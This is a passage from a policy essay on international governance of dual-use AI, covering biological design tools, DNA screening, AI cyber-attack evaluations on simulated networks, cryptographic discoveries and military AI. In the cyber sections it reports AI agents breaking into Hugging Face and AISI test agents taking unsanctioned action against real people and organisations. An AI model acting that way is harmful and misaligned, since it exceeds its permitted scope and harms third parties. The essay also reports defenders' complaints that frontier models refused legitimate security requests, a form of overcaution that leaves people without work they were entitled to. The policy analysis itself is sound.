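The most serious objection is that members may have little leverage over the United States. The aviation system works well against a small country because its airlines need to land in the United States or Europe, while American and European travellers can manage without those airlines. With frontier AI, these positions are often reversed. If the United States refused to join, members would have to give up the American models that many of their companies depend on, along with products made using those models. As AI writes more of the world's software,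 such a ban would be very expensive to obey and almost impossible to enforce at a border. Threatening to cut off chips would not help much either, because the United States already controls much of that trade.

Trager and colleagues accept that the most powerful states have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. They suggest giving the countries with the most advanced AI industries a larger say in the organisation, much as the IAEA reserves board seats for those most advanced in nuclear technology. This might make membership more attractive to the United States and China, but it would also give them more influence over the standards that apply to their own companies. President Trump has said he opposes "globalist regulation" of AI in any form, so a larger say might not be enough to persuade the United States to join.

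Certification looks more useful for keeping developers from moving to countries with weak rules. Shipping has long had this problem, because owners can register their ships wherever the rules are most lenient. Ports reduced it by inspecting foreign ships on arrival. If the United States and China had already accepted common limits on frontier models, they could use access to their markets and chips to stop developers from avoiding those limits by moving to a third country. But Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods, and people in member countries could still download an uncertified country's open-weight models.

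## Biological design tools

Biological design tools predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological material. They need more international cooperation than most narrow systems do, because an outbreak they helped cause could cross borders. They also bring large benefits. A tool that predicts how a virus might change can help vaccine developers prepare for new variants, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous.

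### Why rules for frontier models miss them

Compute thresholds may miss dangerous biological tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that nobody knows how well training compute predicts what these tools can do. Even the lower threshold for biological models in the revoked 2023 US executive order could have missed a small model trained on unusually revealing data.

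*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) points out that many developers of these tools need only modest computing power and public datasets. A university group can often build one without the advanced chips that export controls cover. It may also publish the tool by default, because scientists expect to check and reuse one another's work.

Biological tools also lack a safeguard that chatbots have. A chatbot can refuse a written request that seems harmful, but a genome model receives only a stretch of genetic code and predicts what comes next. The code contains nothing about the user's purpose, so a vaccine researcher and a terrorist could give the model the same input. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that safeguards for these models have to come mostly from outside the model, such as limits on who can use it. An AI agent that operates the tool for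 someone may refuse, but anyone who can run the tool directly can bypass the agent.

### What the evidence shows about danger and openness

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (2025) is the most systematic survey of the field. Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 tools by Zakaria's count, slightly more than the 1,107 in the review. They judged that 367 might have advanced capabilities and chose 57 of these for detailed assessment. For each tool, they considered what harmful work it could help with, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

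| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action needed | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Nobody can recall those eight, though the developers of the other five may still be able to restrict parts of theirs. Of all 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open component. The researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential usefulness for harm and its accessibility, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier ones.

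The researchers picked the 57 tools from the most advanced, so the 23% figure does not apply to biological tools in general. A red rating also does not show that anyone could cause an outbreak with the tool. Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools in more depth, including by having experts try to misuse them under controlled conditions.

The survey will also go out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers assessed them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned website that would assess new tools as they appear. Summaries would be public, and trusted governments would get the details. This would be a cheap form of international scientific assessment and much faster than the IPCC's.

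An experiment with bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, gives more direct evidence of what the tools can do. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, first released in September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes, starting from a well-studied phage with only 11 genes. The models generated thousands of candidates, and the team used software to select nearly 300 to make and test in the laboratory. Sixteen produced working viruses. A mixture of the new phages also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which might eventually help doctors treat infections that antibiotics cannot.

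The study produced the first whole working genome designed with AI, but it was the genome of a phage, which is very different from a human pathogen. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the team did not train the models on viruses that could harm people. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. Such a virus would have to spread between people, cause serious disease and evade their immune systems, and most changes that help with one of these might not help with the others.

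Someone would also have to make the virus. The review describes a trial with 153 participants in which chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Chatbots have improved since then, and a later analysis argues that such trials understate the risk. A trained scientist would start with skills the novices lacked.

No published study has shown that AI can design a new human pathogen that works. This is only mildly reassuring, because a responsible scientist would not try. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University argue that nobody should use AI to generate genomes of pathogens that infect people, animals or plants, in a commentary described in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. Governments will therefore have to act on indirect evidence or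 wait for a disaster. They may also get little warning, because experts do not have a good sense of how fast the ability to design viruses is advancing, as Allison Berke, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, told Scientific American.

### Restricting the most dangerous data

A developer who cannot get data on dangerous viruses will find it harder to build a model that understands them. Computing power and programming skill are now widely available, but experiments on viruses still need specialists and expensive laboratories. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, therefore propose five "biosecurity data levels". Here is a simplified version:

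| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Data on how certain animal viruses behave | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses harmful | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
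| 4 | Data on changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their programs to the data and receive only results that somebody has checked. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English health records this way. Training a large AI model inside such a system would be harder, because the system would need far more computing power and might have to stop researchers from removing the trained model.

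There is some evidence that withholding data works. The developers of Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 left out certain viral data, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But future models might learn enough from harmless data to fill the gaps. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the levels. They also apply their rules only to new data, since anyone may already have copied the public data.

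They argue that the system can last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. If one country let its scientists publish level 4 data, developers everywhere could use it. However, a country that did no experiments producing such data would have little to publish, so an agreement among the countries with the most advanced virus laboratories could achieve a lot.

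Researchers would face fees and delays. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared secure platform, which could then charge users fees. They also want deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because American committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request.

Fees and foreign security checks would be hardest on scientists in poorer countries. A virologist might even need another government's permission to use data on a virus from their own country. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but that would not help a country study a threat before it spread. In 2007, a similar grievance led Indonesia to stop sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization. Foreign companies could turn the samples into vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. An agreement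 on data would probably need to promise poorer countries access to the platform and a share of the benefits.

### Deciding who may use a tool

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, has published a plan for restricting the tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four risk levels and, at each level, distinguishes between downloading the full model and using it online, where the developer keeps control.

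| Risk level | Who may download the model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The checks also become stricter as the risk rises. At level 2, a developer might only confirm a user's email address and institution. Before letting someone download a level 4 tool, the developer might look at grant documents and call a colleague who knew about the project. Online users face lighter checks because the developer can watch for unusual activity and cut off access. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which anyone can use online but only academic and other non-commercial users can download.

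A developer has to choose a level before release, although later experiments may show that the choice was wrong. Carter and Butchello's example of level 2 is a broad biological model that nobody has tested in the laboratory. They suggest a higher level for models that have produced working new designs. King and colleagues' phages are such designs, but Evo 2 was already public by the time the study appeared in Science. For broad models, it would be safer to start with online access and allow downloads later.

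Developers of the most capable tools would all have to take part, and the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index came from 24 countries. If one country's developers refused, users turned away elsewhere could download an equivalent tool from them. If the open tool was worse, restrictions elsewhere would still gain time. They would gain less if the restricted tool's developer had published its code and training data, because a skilled user with enough computing power could then rebuild it. The effect of restricting a tool therefore depends partly on whether its training data is also restricted.

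Under managed access, developers must pay for hosting, lawyers and staff to check users. A company can usually afford this, but a university group may lose its funding or the one person who knew how the system worked. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access responsibly.

The framework could help or hurt scientists in poorer countries. Tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at famous institutions, and an automatic check might reject a good scientist at a new laboratory in Malawi. But a free online tool would be more useful to that scientist than a free download that needs expensive computers. Much would depend on who ran the service, because some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, has promised broad and equitable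 access to its own tools and might be a more acceptable host.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone must make the physical DNA before a digital design can cause an infection. Most laboratories order this DNA from specialist companies, whose checks do not depend on which design tool the customer used.

The United States has made DNA screening much stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, screen all but the shortest orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, which must report suspicious orders to authorities such as the FBI. An institution that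 breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The US policy on synthetic DNA does not cover private laboratories, or companies that sell only to them. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that American experts have further reservations: NIST may not get enough money to do its job, and the policy does not apply to the many DNA-making machines that laboratories already own. New machines will have to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, but manufacturers of older ones are only encouraged to buy them back or offer a trade-in.

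The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would require the Commerce Department to regulate DNA synthesis more generally. Large American suppliers support legislation for the whole market, because responsible companies now have to compete with rivals that save money by skipping the checks. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also called for mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress*.

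Screening needs wider participation than the other two controls because suppliers in one country without rules could sell to customers anywhere. Partial coverage still helps if customers do not know which companies are careless. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep would-be attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

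Suppose that 80% of companies screen orders and that each of these catches 90% of dangerous ones. A customer who placed a dangerous order with a company picked at random would be caught 72% of the time, while one who knew which companies did not screen would never be caught. Certifying suppliers makes it harder to keep that information from dangerous customers, since honest researchers need to know who is certified. The best solution would be to get the remaining companies to screen too, as secrecy about them may not last.

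Screening should burden most researchers less than restrictions on data or tools, because they can still use any design software. But it may delay their orders, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the American policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Customers in poorer countries may have more trouble proving that they are legitimate, for the same reasons as users of restricted tools. Scientists in countries without a DNA company also depend entirely on how foreign suppliers judge them. A regional body that could vouch for local laboratories would help both the scientists and the suppliers.

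Screening may also become less effective. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that AI and new ways of assembling DNA are making it harder, and say they would change their plans if it stopped working well enough. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well. These would also protect against natural outbreaks, and a country could fund them without waiting for other countries to agree.

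### Which agreements could carry these controls

States already have a norm governing how biology is used, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Nearly every country has joined it, and members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention bans harmful purposes rather than particular technologies, so it already covers weapons designed with AI. It also requires members to stop people on their territory from making biological weapons, and members could agree that this duty includes screening DNA orders.

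The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not reliably catch cheats and could expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. AI makes this trade-off worse, because an inspector would learn little about a government's intentions from finding a design tool that thousands of honest scientists also use. In an NTI exercise about a fictional pandemic, participants concluded that existing security regimes were not equipped for biological threats that involve AI.

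The Australia Group is better suited to dealing with equipment. This group of 42 supplier countries and the European Union was formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made with imported materials. Members agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that need an export licence. The lists already include some DNA-making machines, and members could require built-in screening before they license a sale. China and Russia do not belong to the group, so their manufacturers could still sell machines without screening.

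The group can do much less about design tools. Its controls exempt information in the public domain, which includes published model weights. Its members could agree to require licenses for exports of private weights or data, but that requirement might encourage developers to publish them instead. Developing countries have also complained for decades that the group keeps useful technology from them, even though the Biological Weapons Convention commits its parties to cooperate on peaceful uses of biology.

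Common standards look more promising for screening DNA orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar initiatives in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers. Screening could spread this way without a treaty. If these governments also accepted one another's certificates, a company would have to pass only one set of tests. The governments would need to test one another's certified suppliers occasionally, or companies might apply wherever the checks were weakest.

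Funders and journals may be able to act fastest on data and tools, because they deal with scientists in many countries and can change their conditions without a treaty. Most journals and many funders now expect scientists to publish their data and tools, which often works against security. The journal Science showed that a compromise is possible when it published a study of weaknesses in DNA screening while Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science gave only approved researchers access to the sensitive material. Conditions set by funders and journals would not reach a secret military laboratory or a company that did not want to publish, but many of the tools in the Global Risk Index are already open because their developers wanted other scientists to use them.

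### The case for openness

Open publication lets other scientists find mistakes, repeat experiments and build on the results without asking permission. BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses demonstrate why such research must be done in the open* argues for openness because designed phages could be used against bacteria that resist antibiotics. Bacteria can also suddenly become resistant to a phage, so doctors would need a steady supply of new ones. Restrictions would certainly slow this work in order to prevent a harm that remains hypothetical.

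This is a strong argument against restricting biology in general, but none of the proposals would do that. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave nearly all data open, and Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to reach the higher risk levels. Reviewers could still inspect a restricted model under supervision. Restriction is also easier to reverse than release, because a developer can publish a restricted tool later if it proves harmless but cannot take back an open one that proves dangerous.

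The harder objection is that any list of exceptions may grow. Officials get blamed for outbreaks but rarely for undiscovered medicines, so they have a reason to restrict too much. Deadlines, appeals and a requirement to drop restrictions that testing did not support would help.

Restricting access to the small amount of data that is most dangerous might allow more openness elsewhere. Governments would have less reason to worry about open models, and scientists in poorer countries could keep downloading most tools freely. This approach would fail if models learned to design dangerous viruses from harmless data, so testing whether they can is among the most useful things governments could fund together.

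## Cyber capabilities

Screening DNA orders works because a biological attacker has to get physical material from a supplier. Cyberattacks have no such bottleneck, since a model that finds a flaw in a program can often also write the code to exploit it.

Developers cannot easily leave the dangerous knowledge out of training either, the way the makers of Evo 2 left out viral data. A model learns to break into computers largely by learning to program and reason. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically for attacks, according to UN Today. AISI regards the cyber skills of recent models as a by-product of broader gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Removing these skills would probably make a model a worse programming assistant.

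Attackers and defenders need the same skill, and governments want it too. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years in order to exploit it. In 2017, unknown hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and others then used it in two attacks. The United States blames North Korea for the one that disrupted British hospitals and Russia for the one that disrupted the shipping company Maersk.

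A ban on having such capabilities would therefore require governments to give up a means of spying and their companies to give up good programming tools. Few governments would want this even if they could check that their rivals had done the same. They could not check, because cyber weapons also fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI has measured these capabilities with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, although AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly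 in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of the model completed both ranges in May.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The company's office, management and research systems are separate, and the network has many of the protections security experts recommend. An American security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike the earlier ranges, this one had no route planted by the designers for the attacker to find.

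| Month of AISI's report (2026) | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
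| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an unrelated fault interrupted. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed twelve times in a row only about once in 20 tries.

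AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

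Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network to respond to an intrusion. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and did not use cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

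Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in a benchmark of real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He does not take the AISI result as proof that they could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

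Criminals would not need a reliable model, though, because they could attack many organisations and would not care which ones turned out to be vulnerable. If a model succeeded against only one real network in 100 and each attempt cost $168, a break-in would cost about $16,800 on average, which a ransom could easily repay.

### Giving defenders a head start

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to around 40 technology firms and other institutions instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could first find and fix flaws in their own software. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the programme, Project Glasswing, began with partners including Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Apple and Cisco. It later grew to about 200 organisations, among them NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Within weeks, it had uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws.

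This kind of staged release helps only if defenders can repair their systems before attackers get an equally good model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Claude Mythos Preview, defenders would have until some time between August and November. They might have longer, because AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers can match a jump in capability as large as that model's. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still trailed the leading American models. Haigh expects open-weight models as capable as GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

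In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). That is a short time to repair the world's software. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has written a fix and its customers have installed it, and a hospital may run equipment that nobody has updated for years.

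OpenAI has staged access to individual capabilities instead of holding back a whole model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that it planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but to limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Customers everywhere can then use the model for other work. However, the public version must refuse requests that look like attacks, and requests from defenders often look the same. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of refusals by frontier models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for defenders it has vetted.

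Both approaches let an American company decide which organisations are trustworthy. UN Today objects that Anthropic chose the recipients of Claude Mythos Preview without a government mandate or international oversight. The American government has since become more involved. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This gives the American government a say in these decisions, but not the governments of other countries whose networks are at risk.

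Countries outside the programme still benefit from it, because Glasswing's founding partners make much of the software that the world uses. A ministry in Kenya, for example, benefits from their work whenever it installs an update. But it gets no help with a payment system that a local firm wrote, and an attacker with a good model could find flaws in that system as easily as in Windows. Updates can also endanger users who install them late, because attackers study each fix to learn what was wrong. A programme restricted to large Western companies and institutions may therefore leave poorer countries relatively more exposed than before, even though most of them pose no threat that would justify excluding them.

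### Weaknesses that nobody can quickly fix

Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the software's maker, wait for a fix and then publish it. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, works across borders without a treaty, since a researcher in Brazil can report a flaw to a company in Japan. It works best when one company can fix the product.

Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, are harder to handle because thousands of organisations may use the same method. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, gives full details of a much better attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a digital signature method. Publishing the attack did little harm because HAWK was still a candidate for standardisation, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

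In November, Anthropic showed a separate set of theoretical results to several outside cryptographers before publishing them. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that rumours of a disaster spread anyway. An independent group of cryptographers then reviewed the results and found that they did not break any standard in use.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more serious discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They had told the American government and would not publish their methods. VandeHei reports that the labs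 had not broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December, the NSA urged an immediate move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Most organisations will probably take longer. In the meantime, a spy can store encrypted messages and read them once an attack becomes practical.

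The NSA also asked the two companies to pause such research and continue it only in small teams working closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and that it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement did not announce a pause, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets it as confirming that the companies are still running tests.

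*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on this commercial interest.

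The case for pausing cryptography research is stronger for building attacks than for looking for weaknesses. Looking for weaknesses helps defenders learn which methods to abandon. Once they know that, turning a weakness into a working attack adds much less to their safety and creates something worth stealing, so pausing that work could be sensible even if a rival might eventually do it. Pausing the search for weaknesses would gain perhaps half a year if other developers are as close behind in mathematics as they are in cyber skills, and most organisations will need longer than that to replace their cryptography.

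For other countries, the main concern is that the companies reported the weaknesses to only one government. The NSA issued a public warning, which helps everyone who follows it, but it could have quietly protected American messages and used the weaknesses to read foreign ones. Ollie Whitehouse of the British NCSC has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, so at least one ally seems to know something about it. Governments without such ties have to decide how urgently to replace their systems without knowing what is wrong with them.

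Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a fix exists. If every large country insists on being told first, coordinated disclosure could give intelligence agencies a supply of flaws to exploit.

### Export controls on hacking tools

In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to require export licences for products used to create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", and for the technology used to develop it. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They exempted the intrusion software itself because controlling it might have covered every infected laptop that crossed a border.

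The control on technology caused trouble for defenders. A researcher in Germany who found a flaw in an American browser might need a licence to tell the company how an attacker could exploit it, because the explanation might count as technology for developing intrusion software. In 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Japan that awards researchers prizes for reporting flaws, because of the legal difficulties.

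The US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the rule that year but dropped it after receiving hundreds of comments, most of them critical. In December 2017, Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and narrowed the rule on software. The United States put the amended controls into force only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. AI models took about as long to go from barely writing a coherent paragraph to writing working software.

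The controls did not reliably stop the spyware trade either, because a government that can refuse an export licence may want the sale to go ahead. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it only in 2016, after leaked files exposed the company's dealings with repressive governments. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, and it licensed exports of the phone spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

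Frontier models fit such a rule even less well. The intrusion software controls apply to products "specially designed" for that purpose, which general-purpose models are not. A broader definition would also cover ordinary programming assistants. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried a compute threshold instead, requiring licences to export the private weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The rule would have exempted published weights, and its licence requirement would not have prevented theft.

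A supplier group could still control software built around a model specifically for attacks. But its members would have to exempt defensive work from the start, and a buyer with a good open-weight model might be able to build something similar anyway.

### Rules for states

Norms on how states use cyber capabilities avoid the problem of defining the technology. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly endorsed them that December, and all UN members reaffirmed them in 2021. Under these norms, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime or knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful attacks. If asked, it should also help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.

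The UN's voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace have a poor record. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with a 2017 attack that hit Maersk and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide. As Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an attack on a satellite network cut internet connections across Europe. Western governments blamed Russia and imposed sanctions, but the attacks continued.

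The norms also leave gaps. None of them forbids espionage, which is what states use these skills for most. American agencies say, and China denies, that Chinese hackers have gained access to US power and water systems to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. If nothing has been damaged yet, it is debatable whether that breaks a norm against damaging infrastructure.

A narrower agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi in 2015 was only slightly more successful. They agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Chinese intrusions into American companies declined, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

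It is hard to know how many attacks the norms have prevented, but they have at least given governments a common basis for condemning attacks. The norms work best when victims can tell who attacked them, and AI may make this harder. For example, a criminal gang and a military unit using the same downloaded model might leave similar traces.

AI also makes some of the existing norms more useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no state had ordered the attack, so a rule about what governments do would not have covered it. The norms on territory and assistance come closer to covering it, because they concern what a state should do about attacks by others. States could agree that these norms apply to AI agents running in their data centres without negotiating a new treaty. They can also ask for help through a directory the UN opened in 2024, which lists officials whom governments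 can contact about serious cyber incidents. More than 100 countries have joined it.

### Sharing the defence

The most promising forms of cooperation spread the benefits of cyber capabilities and do not depend on keeping them from anyone. Each repair to widely used software adds to the total, so the work is worth doing even if rivals contribute nothing. A country that pays to fix a free program helps everyone who runs it. Common standards also help, because a bank that moves to post-quantum cryptography still has to exchange data with foreign banks. This gives governments a reason to agree on the same methods and a similar timetable.

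Shared testing suits cyber capabilities too, as long as governments exchange results and general methods rather than working attacks. It would also let some countries avoid running dangerous tests themselves. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Since this happened at one of the best-equipped public testers, small, less experienced institutes should probably rely on others' results.

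Staged release would be fairer if the recipients included more countries' computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks. Developers could give these teams online access to a new model, monitor its use and cut off anyone who used it to attack others. Under one of the 11 UN norms, states should neither attack such teams nor use them for attacks, so they are a natural group to trust first.

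That trust would have limits, because some response teams belong to intelligence agencies. Britain's is part of the NCSC, which is itself part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A developer could ask such a team to work only on its own country's software, but many of the flaws it found would also exist in other countries' systems. The developer could also require the team to report every flaw to the software's maker by a fixed date, and could check those reports against its own record of what the model had found. This would be much easier than finding out what an intelligence agency does with its own model.

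## Military uses of AI

Armed forces use many of the same AI models as companies and hospitals, so a ban on military AI would be hard to separate from a ban on AI. This is partly why Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone, and why some people advise states to govern how armed forces use AI instead of which AI they have. But this works only if other states can see what an armed force does. They can usually see an attack, but may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

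### Why a rule has to attach to an act

Armed forces were once ahead of civilians in many technologies, including satellite navigation. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), an article in The Ploughshares Monitor, explains that most advances in AI now come from companies, whose developers seldom design with military uses in mind. In Ukraine, software that interprets images has helped the army track Russian troops in drone footage.

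*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes American plans to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services and to use AI to analyse the information passing between them. Defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to build military software on frontier models.

Suppose an army runs one general-purpose model on its own servers. In a single day, it might use the model to schedule fuel deliveries, summarise drone reports and rank bridges to attack. A hospital could use the same weights to plan nurses' shifts. An inspector who studied the weights might learn what the model could do, but not how the army had used it. The army's record of requests would show this, but would also reveal the army's plans.

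Inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had an easier task than inspectors of military AI would have. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained experts could check these measurements independently, while no comparable test can detect in advance that an AI system will do harm.

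A norm on use, such as a ban on attacks that no person has approved, would let the army keep using its model for fuel deliveries. But compliance would depend on how its officers made decisions, which is even harder to inspect than software.

### What the United States and China have promised

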